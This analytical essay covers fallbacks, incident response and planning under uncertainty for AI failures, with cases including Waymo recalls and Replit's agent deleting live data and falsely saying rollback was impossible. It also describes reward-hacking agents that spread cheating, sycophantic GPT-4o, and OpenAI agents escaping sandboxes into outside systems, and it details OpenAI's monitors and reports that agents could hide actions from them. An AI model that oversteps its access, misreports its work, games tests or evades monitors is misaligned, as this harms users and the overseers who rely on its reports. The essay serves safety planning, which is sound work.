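A company that discovers a fault in a whole fleet can stop using the fleet where the fault matters. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car reached an impassable flooded stretch of a 40 mph road. On faster roads, the software might slow the car for standing water without stopping it. Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026) reports that Waymo tightened its weather restrictions and changed its maps the same day. Waymo later recalled 3,791 vehicles.

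This kind of fallback doesn't depend on the ability that failed. A car that misjudges deep water can still follow a map that excludes flooded roads, but somebody has to know which roads are flooded. In May, Waymo paused its service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets, so it apparently needed a broader restriction than its first one.

*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), from the federal road safety regulator NHTSA, lists six events in Phoenix on 11 and 19 April in which Waymo cars drove past ramp closure signs into freeway construction zones. Waymo stopped freeway rides in May, recalled nearly 3,900 vehicles in June and returned to the freeways in July, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026).

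*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the problem came back, with eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. On 5 November three robotaxis entered an active construction zone near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic. Waymo said there were no collisions or injuries. On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then took its cars off freeways in its other markets. Later that month it recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles, with the freeway restriction as the interim remedy.

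The restriction worked, since a car that never enters a freeway can't drive into a closed freeway lane. It made trips longer by keeping Waymo's cars on surface streets, where they have a good crash record. But Waymo lifted it too early. A company can impose a restriction without knowing how often the fault occurs, but needs some estimate before removing it. To show that its new software enters fewer than 1 in 1,000 closed lanes, Waymo would need its cars to pass about 3,000 closures in a row without a mistake. They could do this with a safety driver on board or partly in simulation, provided the simulated closures resembled real ones.

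The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* reports that the ban will stay until Waymo demonstrates "effective corrective actions". The fixes made after the May incidents presumably looked effective too, so it would help to agree in advance on how many closures, and what kinds, the cars must handle correctly.

### Separation and rollback at Replit

A restriction on a software agent is useful only if something other than the agent enforces it. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a technology entrepreneur, was trying out Replit's coding agent and had told it not to change anything. The agent still had the access it needed to make changes, and it deleted live records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies.

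Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that an agent working in development had deleted production data and that this should never be possible (LatestLY, 2025). Replit began automatically separating development and production databases. It also started work on a mode in which the agent can discuss a plan but can't change the code. Separating the databases would protect against a confused agent as well as a disobedient one, unless the agent finds a key to production, as PocketOS's agent did.

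Replit also had a working rollback, but its agent told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible in this case. He tried it anyway and recovered his data. Fortune quotes him as saying that he would challenge such a statement in future. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reports that Railway also at first indicated that it couldn't recover PocketOS's data. Restore instructions should therefore be easy to find without asking the agent, and should name someone at the hosting company who knows about every copy of the data.

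Even a successful rollback loses the records added since the last backup. If the coding company backs up its database once a night, a deletion at a random moment destroys an average of 12 hours of new records. With 2.6 restores a year, staff would have to re-enter about 31 hours' worth of bookings and payments each year. A rollback also can't unsend emails or recall orders the agent has already placed with suppliers. Going back to an earlier model works only if that model is still available and compatible with whatever the new one has changed.

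### When one cause disables several safeguards

The estimate of 0.052 unrecoverable losses a year assumes that the agent's commands don't affect the backups. Suppose instead that 5% of the 2.6 commands that get past the filter each year also destroy the backup, as a command that deletes a whole storage volume might. The other 95% leave it alone, and it is then unusable 1 time in 50 as before:

2.6 × 0.05 = 0.13 losses a year from commands that destroy both

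2.6 × 0.95 × 1/50 ≈ 0.05 losses a year from the rest

The total is about 0.18 losses a year, or one every five or six years instead of one every 19. The shared cause produces most of the losses even though it affects only 1 command in 20.

A second backup helps only if the agent can't reach it:

| Backups | Expected losses a year |
|---|---|
| One, which the agent's commands never destroy | 0.052 |
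| One, which 5% of the commands destroy | 0.18 |
| Two, both of which those 5% destroy | 0.13 |
| Two, one of them out of the agent's reach | 0.004 |

The last two rows assume that the copies otherwise fail independently. If both backups are within reach, the company could add more like them and still expect at least 0.13 losses a year. If one is out of reach, the company meets the limit of 0.01 in its safety case.

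The 5% is hard to measure because it amounts to one event in nearly eight years, and the company would learn the figure mainly from actual data losses. But the engineers don't need a precise figure to see that the fourth row is much better than the third. They can test this by giving somebody the agent's credentials in a copy of the whole environment and asking them to destroy every backup.

Identical copies of software share mistakes. According to *GURU*, the established defence for digital controls in nuclear plants is to use different designs. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) describes Simplex as a way to get this diversity, because its backup controller works differently from the main one. But different designs can still fail on the same cases, as Leveson and Knight's programs did.

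### Agents that check other agents

A company might use a second AI agent as a safeguard against the first. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments with 20,111 agents on how much agents influence each other's misbehaviour. The agents received programming problems in which one test required a wrong answer, so correct code would fail it. An agent could pass by cheating, for example by writing code that recognised the test and returned the required answer. The instructions forbade cheating and told agents to report a task they couldn't complete.

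In the first experiment, 7% of agents working alone cheated. In teams with a shared record of earlier work, 94% of those who saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted went on to cheat, against 4% of those who saw only honest work. Suppose a company gives three agents the same problem and trusts an answer if all three agree. If each cheats 7% of the time independently, all three will cheat in

0.07 × 0.07 × 0.07 ≈ 0.0003 of cases, or about 1 in 2,900

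But if the second and third agents can see that the first agent's cheat was accepted, the figure is closer to

0.07 × 0.94 × 0.94 ≈ 0.06, or about 1 in 16

The three agents are then hardly better than one.

An agent can still be a good reviewer. One that read the code before deciding whether to accept it approved only 1 of 172 cheats. But the rejected cheats stayed in the record, and 59 of the 172 agents who saw them also cheated. Keeping rejected work out of the record might prevent this, but Vaid hasn't tested it. In networks of 256 agents, where nothing was marked as accepted, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. After three rounds, 12% of agents were cheating when honest agents posted warnings, compared with 30% when they didn't.

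Replacing the agent may be an easy fallback. Agents that had seen a cheat accepted cheated on a new problem in the same conversation 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%, respectively.

Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them, so the results don't show how often cheating would start and spread in an ordinary company. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Choosing a different model as the reviewer might therefore help. But Vaid mentions another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did, so a company would have to test the two models it plans to use together, with the shared files and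 messages they will have at work.

### Testing a fallback

The coding company's engineers have restored one database in three hours. They should also test what happens when several need restoring at once. If a faulty model update damages four databases on the same morning and the engineers have to restore them one after another, the last will be ready after 12 hours, although the company claims it can restore a database within four hours. The engineers should test the approval queue in a similar way, by having every agent ask for help at once, and decide what each agent does if nobody answers.

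To look for shared causes, a team can list everything that the agent, the filter and the backups have in common, such as a token, a hosting company or the one employee who knows the password. The team can then remove these one at a time and try to restore from the backups. Smith and a colleague, Matt Wansley, have called for robotaxi companies to plan for similar failures, including lost communications and overwhelmed remote assistants and retrieval crews. A drill that combines these problems is more realistic than separate drills, because an earthquake could cause them all at once.

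The company should test the handover in both directions. When the agent stops, somebody has to find out which tasks it left half finished, and the test should measure how long that takes. The company also needs a rule for giving the work back. If the agent returns as soon as a warning clears, it may switch on and off repeatedly, so the engineers should require a wider safety margin for switching back than for switching away. People outside the company may also be involved in the handover. Koopman suggested that Waymo hold mock disaster drills and invite city officials. If the officials had called the hotline during a realistic drill, they might have discovered the long waits before an ambulance depended on the hotline.

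If a fallback passed four full drills a year for three years, this would rule out only failure rates above roughly 1 in 4. Drills are still worth running because they reveal faults, and a drill that always succeeds is probably too easy.

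## Can an AI failure be detected and stopped in time?

Drills usually begin when somebody announces them. In a real failure, people first have to notice that something is wrong and then decide to act, which can take far longer than the shutdown or the restore. They prevent serious harm only if

detection time + decision time + stopping time < time to serious harm

Suppose the coding agent begins corrupting customer records at a rate of 200 an hour. The company checks its records once a night, so it notices after 12 hours on average. An engineer then takes half an hour to decide what to do, and cutting the agent off takes 35 seconds, or about 0.01 hours. By then the agent has corrupted

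200 × (12 + 0.5 + 0.01) ≈ 2,500 records

If the company checked every half hour, the average detection time would fall to 15 minutes and the damage to about 150 records. About 100 of those would be damaged during the half hour the engineer spends deciding, and only two during the shutdown, so a faster off switch could save at most two records. The company would do better to let the engineer stop the agent first and investigate afterwards, though this would cause some needless stoppages.

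### Deciding in advance who can stop what

Incident response means detecting a failure that has begun, containing it, repairing the damage and reviewing what happened. *From Crisis to Control* (Neilon, 2024) describes a four-stage framework from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. The framework is for companies whose models are already in public use.

In the first stage, preparation, a company works out what could go wrong and chooses triggers, which are the events that should start a response. It also writes a playbook that gives each person a role. For the coding agent, part of the playbook might look like this:

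| Trigger | Who can act | First action |
|---|---|---|
| Agent deletes live data | Monitoring software, without asking anyone | Cancel the agent's credentials |
| Agent changes twice as many records as usual in an hour | Engineer on call, without a manager's approval | Let the agent read data but not change it |
| Customer reports a wrong booking | Support staff, who must tell the engineer within 15 minutes | Compare the record with last night's copy |

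In the second stage, staff monitor the model and outside sources such as user complaints, and classify each incident by its urgency and possible impact. In the third, they contain the problem, for example by blocking particular users, limiting how often people can use the model, switching off one feature or, as a last resort, withdrawing the model. In the fourth, they fix the cause, test the model again and write down what they learned. Neilon points out that a developer can do little of this once it has published a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), because other people can run their own copies.

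Until April 2025, NIST used a similar four-phase cycle in its guidance on computer security incidents. In the revised version, NIST treats preparation as part of running the whole organisation. It also recommends that teams apply lessons during an incident, because recovery can now take weeks or months and a review at the end may come too late to prevent the next incident.

A playbook is of little use if the person it names can't stop the system. The nonprofit Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) finds it unclear which body inside Google DeepMind can halt a deployment independently of the company's executives. It also recommends removing the power of OpenAI's leadership to override the Safety Advisory Group, the internal body that reviews risk decisions. Executives may have good reason to keep the final say, since stopping a major product is expensive. But if an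 engineer has to find an executive at three in the morning, the search delays the decision.

### The GPT-4o rollback

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and the update made it sycophantic, so that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI reported the following month that the update had done well in its standard tests and that users in a small trial had seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests used to approve a release measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released the update.

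Users noticed the flattery within days. OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April, changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday to reduce the flattery, and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI could recover because it still had a usable earlier model and could switch everyone back to it. Detection was slower than recovery and relied on the users whom the update might harm.

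Whether four days was fast enough depends on the user. For most people, a few days of flattery was a nuisance, but someone in a mental health crisis could come to harm in a single conversation. *OpenAI's myopia just keeps causing alignment problems*, an opinion post, blames the sycophancy on training with users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and argues that the model continued to contribute to delusions and suicides after the rollback. The post doesn't establish how often this happened, but a rollback does restore any faults the earlier version had.

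OpenAI caught a later problem before it reached the public. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a model trained for long tasks, which a limited number of OpenAI staff were using. They saw failures that the tests before deployment had again missed, and OpenAI paused access. It turned the failures into new tests, added monitoring of the model's whole course of action, and then restored limited access. Far fewer people were using the model when the problem appeared than in the earlier case.

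### The warning signs before July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI models being tested accessed outside systems without permission, including those of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion and disclosed it on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its models were responsible.

OpenAI could have discovered earlier that it was failing to contain its agents. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), one of the company's teams saw an agent use the internet without permission in late May. On 4 July, agent activity caused an outage in an internal service, and the next day the company opened a security incident. The security team removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the service, and the tests resumed. But the leaders of the response didn't know the significance of what the other team had seen,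 so they dealt with the security weakness without recognising the wider failure.

The agents had regained internet access by 8 July. OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, 11 days later, and the company connected the activity to Hugging Face on the 20th and announced its involvement on the 21st. The response was quick once somebody understood the alert, but the intrusion at Hugging Face had begun more than a week earlier.

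OpenAI already had monitors that read its models' chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. It ran them on many training runs and on most internal use of coding agents, but not on these tests. Much of the planning for AI incidents also gives limited coverage to internal models. The four-stage framework is for models in public use, and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers internal models only in some cases, where the risk comes from a model circumventing oversight. An internal test has no customers to complain and no outside users to block, so the developer has to do nearly all the detecting itself.

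### The August pause and the cost of monitoring

OpenAI first paused the use of frontier models in its research clusters for jobs that could run code or use tools with internet access. It then restored jobs one at a time as it secured them. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and that its largest planned training run was still on hold. The delay came partly from the incident and partly from the separate evidence about Astra's hacking ability.

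The investigation was expensive too. Experts told Fortune (2026) that the computing alone had probably cost between $4 million and $15 million.

OpenAI estimates that the expanded monitoring needs ongoing compute equal to roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored, where inference means running a model to produce output. The estimate excludes unmonitored work and the computing used to update a model during training, so monitoring takes a smaller share of the company's total computing. At the same proportion, a company that spent £100,000 a year running agents would pay about £20,000 more for monitoring.

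NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* describes a system that checks for problems in stages. Small detectors called activation probes look for suspicious patterns in a model's internal activity. OpenAI makes them sensitive, so they raise many false alarms. A second model reviews the agent's recent reasoning and actions. If it also finds something suspicious, an investigating agent examines the history in more detail and can run code to check the evidence. In sensitive cases, a further automated investigation compares the agent's transcript with network records before deciding whether to alert a person, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI*.

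The later checks are necessary because serious misbehaviour is rare. At the coding agent's 10,000 tasks a week, a detector that wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless tasks raises about 50 false alarms a week. Even if it also catches the one destructive command a fortnight, 99% of its alarms are false, and engineers will soon stop taking them seriously. Suppose a second check dismisses 98% of the false alarms but also 10% of the real ones. Staff then get

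50 × 0.02 = 1 false alarm a week

0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 real alarms a week

Nearly a third of the alarms are now real, but one destructive command in ten gets no response.

OpenAI is still evaluating whether its probes detect unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour, so it also sends the reviewing model a random 5% of the activity they don't flag. If a new kind of misbehaviour happens once and the probes miss it, the sample has a 5% chance of including it. If it happens 20 times and the probes miss it each time, the chance of including at least one case is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The sample is better for detecting repeated misbehaviour than for stopping the first instance. For frontier reinforcement learning and internal use of Codex, its coding agent, OpenAI sends activity directly to the reviewing model without using the probes.

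The company also changed its response to serious alerts. Its safety, security and research teams have 30 minutes to establish that an alert is false, and if they can't, the company expects them to pause the activity. Staff therefore don't have to prove that something is wrong before they stop a suspicious job. This rule is sensible when a pause loses only a few hours of computing.

### The September alert

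On 20 September, an OpenAI research model got through a gap in its internet restrictions during training and reached an outside chatbot. It sent at least 20 queries, including one about the capital of France. Business Today reports that the monitoring system flagged the breach within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

The training run should have stopped automatically but continued, Doan reported in *Another OpenAI sandbox fails, agentic AI system gains internet access*. Somebody stopped it by hand about two and a half hours later. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* quotes OpenAI as saying the failure led to "confusion around whether it should have been stopped". Detection took only about a tenth of the total time. If this was one of the severe alerts covered by the August rule, staff should have paused the run within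 half an hour.

OpenAI's search for similar cases also made the monitoring look less reliable. Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* reports that agents had reached outside services by the same general route before, and that the monitoring had sometimes rated those cases as less severe than the company expected. An agent's failure to get the information it was looking for had sometimes counted as a sign that it hadn't got out. The 15-minute detection is evidence that the monitors can catch an unplanned escape, but it doesn't show how often they miss one.

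OpenAI paused training with tools on its most capable models and said it would not resume training the model involved. During the pause, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments, and it fixed the several ways out that they found. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*, the company resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, so the company no longer depends on catching every misuse of a connection.

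### Incidents discovered months later

A review can reveal failures that nobody noticed at the time. On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines gained unauthorised access to an Australian health services portal. Mediafax reports that OpenAI discovered this 54 days later, on 11 August, while reviewing its models' activity, and told the Australian government 30 days after that, on 10 September. Australian officials said the agent had not accessed anyone's personal data. A legal reporting deadline that starts at discovery could have shortened only the second delay.

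By late September OpenAI had notified dozens of outside organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. By 23 October the number had passed 100, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The company was still working through old records, so the increase doesn't mean that the agents were getting worse. Anyone who had counted the incidents in August would have got far too low a figure. Until somebody told them, the affected organisations also had less reason to check their systems or change their passwords.

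On 16 September OpenAI introduced a procedure for such cases. Employees can flag possible incidents, safety and alignment teams investigate them, and the company decides which to publish. The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026) describes the first six reports, including some on models that hid their mistakes and agents that shared files without permission. OpenAI warned that the reports don't show how often its models misbehave. The reports can still help other companies choose triggers. A working channel for employees might have brought the May observation to the right people before July.

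### What the replay test can show

OpenAI later replayed the recorded activity from July with its new monitors running. The monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped their test environment, more than 30 hours before the breach at Hugging Face. With that much warning, even September's slow response would have been fast enough.

The result is useful but weak evidence about the next incident. According to its August report, OpenAI had improved its monitors during the investigation so that they could better recognise the kinds of behaviour that occurred in July. A monitor adjusted after an incident ought to recognise that incident. Similarly, if the coding company added PocketOS's deletion command to its filter, the filter would catch that command in a replay, but the engineers would learn almost nothing about whether it would catch other commands.

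Agents in a recording can't react to a monitor, but a live model that notices one might hide its reasoning or act faster. A newer model might also need much less than 30 hours to do the same damage. The replay measured the time until an alert, not the time until the run was stopped. In September, the alert came promptly but the run continued for hours. According to Diario TI, the replay was OpenAI's own reconstruction, and nobody has published an independent check of it.

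OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* acknowledges that researchers don't know how well test results carry over to unfamiliar situations. The exercises with teams of agents were a better test than the replay because the agents could look for new routes. OpenAI said it found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. But a more difficult attack could still succeed, and the outside reviewers from METR and Redwood Research had found a way for agents to hide hundreds of actions.

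An unannounced exercise would test more of the response. The coding company could ask an outsider to choose a harmless fault and a date without telling the engineers on call or the people who adjust the monitor. The outsider might have an agent alter dummy customer records on a Saturday night, then time how long the company takes to notice, decide what to do and stop the agent. A single missed alarm could reveal a fault that no replay would have included.

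### Control Room

OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system for stopping research jobs, which the company introduced in November. When a researcher starts a job, the job's software gets an identification number from Control Room. It sends this number with each request for model output to the inference engine, the software that runs the model, and the engine checks whether the job still has permission. To stop the job, a person or a monitoring system withdraws that permission through Control Room, and the engine then refuses further requests.

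The stop mechanism works without support from the research software. Raj explains that OpenAI's research code is spread across many projects and changes often, but all requests for model output go through a few shared routes. The company can therefore maintain the mechanism in one place instead of relying on every researcher to build it correctly.

Control Room is fail-closed, so if it goes down, the inference engines refuse all requests until it is working again. OpenAI applied this first to research on frontier models and planned to extend it to other work within days, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. It also checks continually for models running outside the system. A fault in Control Room could halt much research at once, which may tempt staff to bypass it. Fail-closed operation also doesn't protect against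 Control Room wrongly approving a job.

The limit of 35 seconds starts when Control Room receives an order to stop. Engines don't check every request afresh, because there are too many, so they can rely on a stored permission for a short time after somebody has withdrawn it. OpenAI is trying to reduce the delay to zero, but its other targets allow much more time:

| Step | Longest time if everyone meets the target |
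|---|---|
| Reviewing model next checks the agent's activity | 30 minutes (planned) |
| Monitoring system alerts staff | 30 minutes |
| Staff decide whether the alert is false | 30 minutes |
| Control Room stops the model's output | 35 seconds |

Together these take about an hour and a half, and the final stop accounts for less than 1% of that. OpenAI no longer requires a human decision in one important case. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a job now stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. This addresses the confusion in September, if the monitoring detects the access and the automatic order works this time.

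Automatic stopping is harder to justify for vaguer signs of trouble, because false alarms are common. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that OpenAI hasn't published how often it has used Control Room or how many stops were unnecessary. Without those figures, outsiders can't judge how readily staff will let a monitor halt their work.

Cutting off a model's output doesn't stop other software it has started. If the coding agent has started a script that deletes old records one by one, the script can keep running, so the engineers also have to cancel the database credentials it uses. The deletion at PocketOS took nine seconds, so a stop that took 35 seconds would have been too late even with a perfect monitor. Only a delay on deletions, like the one Railway has since added, would have left time to cancel it. Such a delay wouldn't help if an agent emailed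 the customer records to a stranger.

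## How to divide effort when likelihoods are poorly known

The hardest objection to planning is still that no budget covers every failure, so a company has to rank them. It often has only a vague idea of how likely each failure is, and in that case what it should buy depends on the rule it uses to choose.

### Three rules applied to one table

Suppose the company can afford one of three safeguards. The first is a change log, which would let engineers undo gradual corruption. The second is a separate backup, which would protect against deletion. The third is a basic version of both, with a log covering only the most important records and a weekly backup. The table shows the total cost for a year, including the safeguard, in thousands of pounds. The figures are invented and assume at most one failure a year.

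| Safeguard | Nothing goes wrong | Agent corrupts records | Agent deletes the database |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change log | 20 | 40 | 1,020 |
| Separate backup | 60 | 200 | 70 |
| Basic version of each | 40 | 120 | 240 |

One rule is to minimise the expected loss, which requires probabilities. The company has made deletion less likely by replacing the agent's token, and its analysts' best guesses are now 1% a year for deletion and 15% for corruption. The expected cost with the change log is

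0.84 × 20 + 0.15 × 40 + 0.01 × 1,020 = 33

The same calculation gives about 81 for the separate backup and 54 for the basic versions, so the company should buy the change log.

People who use the maximin rule ignore the probabilities and choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. They would buy the separate backup, because its worst outcome is 200, compared with 240 for the basic versions and 1,020 for the change log.

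In robust decision making, analysts test each option under many different assumptions and look for one that does acceptably well across them. Suppose the company's analysts admit that the chance of corruption could be anywhere from 5% to 30%, and the chance of deletion anywhere from 0.1% to 10%. The managers can accept an expected cost of up to 90. It is enough to test the extremes, because the expected cost rises steadily with each probability:

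| Chance of corruption | Chance of deletion | Change log | Separate backup | Basic version of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.1% | 22 | 67 | 44 |
| 30% | 0.1% | 27 | 102 | 64 |
| 5% | 10% | 121 | 68 | 64 |
| 30% | 10% | 126 | 103 | 84 |

Only the basic versions stay below 90 throughout, so this rule leads to a third answer. If the best guesses are right, the basic versions cost £21,000 a year more than the change log, which is the price of protection against wrong guesses. The analysts still have to judge likelihood, because if they thought deletion could be as likely as 15%, the basic versions could cost 94 and no option would pass.

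### When the worst case should decide

Sunstein (2020), in *Maximin*, calls the maximin rule generally "a terrible idea for regulatory policy", but allows some exceptions. One is Knightian uncertainty, in which people can list the possible outcomes but can't assign probabilities to them. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, takes three conditions for using maximin from the philosopher John Rawls: nobody has reliable probabilities, the person choosing would give up little by playing safe, and the riskier options could end in a disaster that person can't accept. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner adds that the disaster must be realistic.

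The company meets these conditions only in part. At worst, it would lose about £1 million with the change log. That would nearly ruin a firm worth £1.2 million, so the managers have a good reason to reject that option. But the separate backup's worst outcome is only £40,000 better than that of the basic versions, and the backup costs £20,000 more in every year when nothing goes wrong. The managers can sensibly use the worst case to reject options that could ruin the company, then compare the rest by cost.

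Sunstein thinks that eliminating the worst cases for AI as a whole would also eliminate large gains in health, safety and wealth. Planning for the worst case suits narrower decisions better. For example, if an agent hardly ever needs to delete a storage volume, the company loses almost nothing by withdrawing its permission to do so.

Maximin reasoning can also rest on an unstated guess about the alternatives. In 1983 the social theorist Jon Elster applied it to nuclear power and wrote that sun, wind and water were too doubtful to be more than "interesting side options". Sunstein considers the example badly out of date, but asks what probability judgement was implicit in that claim.

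He also thinks complete ignorance is rare. Officials can often say that the chance of a catastrophe is between 1% and 5%, and a range like that may be all they need.

### Working backwards from the decision

In robust decision making, a method developed at the research organisation RAND, analysts start with a plan and look for the conditions in which it fails, instead of predicting the future and choosing a plan to suit it. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes its use for a water agency in Southern California. The agency's 2005 plan relied on using more groundwater and recycled water, and did not account for climate change. RAND tested the plan in 200 cases with different assumptions about the climate, prices and how well the agency would carry it out. In 120 of them, the total cost was at least 20% above the original estimate.

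The expensive cases all had less rain, less of that rain reaching the aquifers, and larger climate effects on imported water than expected. RAND then added a rule to the plan: every five years, the agency would compare expected supply and demand, and act if the gap exceeded a set size. The rule reduced the number of expensive cases from 120 to about 30, and adding some extra recycling and water storage early on reduced it to 25.

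A simple rule removed three-quarters of the failures without anyone having to predict the rainfall, which is good evidence for planning with triggers. But the improvement was in a computer model, and failure in 120 of 200 cases doesn't mean a 60% chance of failure, because the analysts chose which assumptions to include.

The coding company can also calculate how likely deletion must be to change its choice. If the chance of corruption is 15%, the change log is cheaper than the basic versions unless the chance of deletion exceeds about 3.6% a year. Two engineers who put the chance of deletion at 0.1% and 3% don't need to settle their disagreement, because they should buy the change log on either estimate.

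### The break-even probability

The same reasoning gives a simple test for a single plan. Suppose a failure has probability p each year and would cause a loss L. A plan costs C a year and would save a share r of the loss. Without the plan the expected loss is pL, and with it the company pays C + p(1 − r)L. The plan is worth buying if

C + p(1 − r)L < pL

which simplifies to

p > C ÷ (rL)

For example, the company might keep an up-to-date plan for moving to another hosting provider in case its own closes the account. The plan costs £500 a year and would halve a loss of £1 million. In units of £100, C is 5 and L is 10,000, so the threshold is

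5 ÷ (0.5 × 10,000) = 0.001, or 0.1% a year

If experts put the probability between 0.2% and 1%, the company should buy the plan. Every figure in that range leads to the same decision, so paying for more research to settle the experts' fivefold disagreement would waste money.

If their range is 0.001% to 1%, the plan could be a bargain or a waste, and a better estimate could change the decision. But the value of that estimate is limited. If the two ends of the range are equally likely, the average probability is about 0.5%, so without further research the company should buy the plan. Learning the true figure would save the company nearly £500 a year if the plan turned out to be unnecessary. There is a 50% chance of that, so the company should pay no more than about £250 a year for the research.

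The thresholds also help the company decide where to spend its analysts' time:

| Plan | Yearly cost | Loss if the failure happens | Share saved | Threshold | Experts' range | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move to another hosting provider | £500 | £1 million | 50% | 0.1% | 0.2% to 1% | Buy |
| Keep lawyers on call for a data leak | £10,000 | £500,000 | 20% | 10% | 0.1% to 2% | Don't buy |
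| Train staff to take bookings by hand | £4,000 | £1 million | 40% | 1% | 0.1% to 5% | Estimate further |

Only the staff training needs a better estimate. Planners can do much of the ranking with an upper or lower bound on the probability instead of an exact figure. They need more precise estimates if several plans pass the test and the budget won't cover them all.

Mueller and Stewart (2014), in *Evaluating Counterterrorism Spending*, applied the test to the extra $75 billion a year that the United States was spending on domestic security after the attacks of 11 September 2001. They assumed that this spending halved the risk. It would then break even only if the country, with no security measures at all, would have suffered about three attacks as costly as those of 2001 every four years. In the twelve years after 2001, 54 cases came to light of Islamist terrorists planning or carrying out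 violence in the country, who killed 19 people in total. Mueller and Stewart concluded that the increase was too large.

They judged the FBI more favorably. Its $3 billion a year would pay for itself if it prevented 90% of the damage from one attack on the scale of those in 2001 every 60 years. Their results depend on what they count as a loss. They left out the cost of the wars that followed the attacks, and including it would lower every break-even threshold.

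### Very large losses

When L is the death of everyone, almost any probability passes the test. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) models a one-off risk of extinction at the moment AI takes over, and finds a break-even probability of 0.28%. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, values avoiding a 1% risk of death at about $100,000 a person, which is more than a year's GDP per head. Under most of the assumptions he tried, he found that spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing AI risk was justified, even if the welfare of future generations counted for nothing. Jones told Stanford's business school (Gilson, 2026) that he couldn't say exactly what the right number was.

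Spending 1% of GDP for 20 years costs a fifth of one year's GDP. Under the formula, it has to remove roughly a fifth of a 1% risk to break even, or about 2% of a 10% risk. Whether the money would reduce the risk at all matters more than a tenfold disagreement about p, because no value of p justifies a plan for which r is zero.

Some decisions don't depend on how likely catastrophe is. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) models ways to free up computing for AI safety work, such as taking it from customers or cutting other research. Lowering the model's assumed chance of catastrophe from 75% to 25% doesn't move the threshold for choosing between these options, because the threshold depends on ratios between hazards. This assumes that a pause in development would cut the hazard by the same proportion in both cases.

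### Harm that nobody can reverse

A recovery plan has an r of zero if there is nothing left to recover. The coding company faces a small version of this problem when customer records leak, because it can restore deleted records but can't reverse a leak once strangers have read them. Reducing such harm depends almost entirely on prevention.

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, a report from Apollo Research, sort the ways people might lose control of AI by how severe the harm is and how hard it is to stop. They reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios, of which 12 were concrete enough for them to estimate the economic damage. They propose three degrees, and the last column here adds what each implies for planning:

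| Degree | Description | Concrete scenarios | What people can do afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deviation | Limited harm that is easy to stop, below about $1.4 billion | 0 | Repair and restore |
| Bounded loss of control | Great damage that is hard and costly to contain, but possible | 8 | Contain the damage and rebuild |
| Strict loss of control | Permanent and total harm, such as human extinction | 4 | Nothing |

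The $1.4 billion figure is the US government's 2011 threshold for a cyberattack of national importance, adjusted for inflation. Stix and colleagues class the Replit agent's deletion of a live database as a deviation. They don't count deviations as loss of control, though they think some may be early warnings of it. Their chart of the scenarios uses the same estimate of economic damage for both severity and persistence, so it can't show a disaster that is severe but easy to stop, which is the kind for which an emergency plan would be most useful.

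They give no probabilities for any scenario. Nor do they rely on tests of what a model can do, because researchers don't agree on which abilities would lead to loss of control. They recommend working on three things outside the model:

- the deployment context, meaning what the system is for and where it runs
- its affordances, such as tools and connections
- its permissions, meaning what it may do with them

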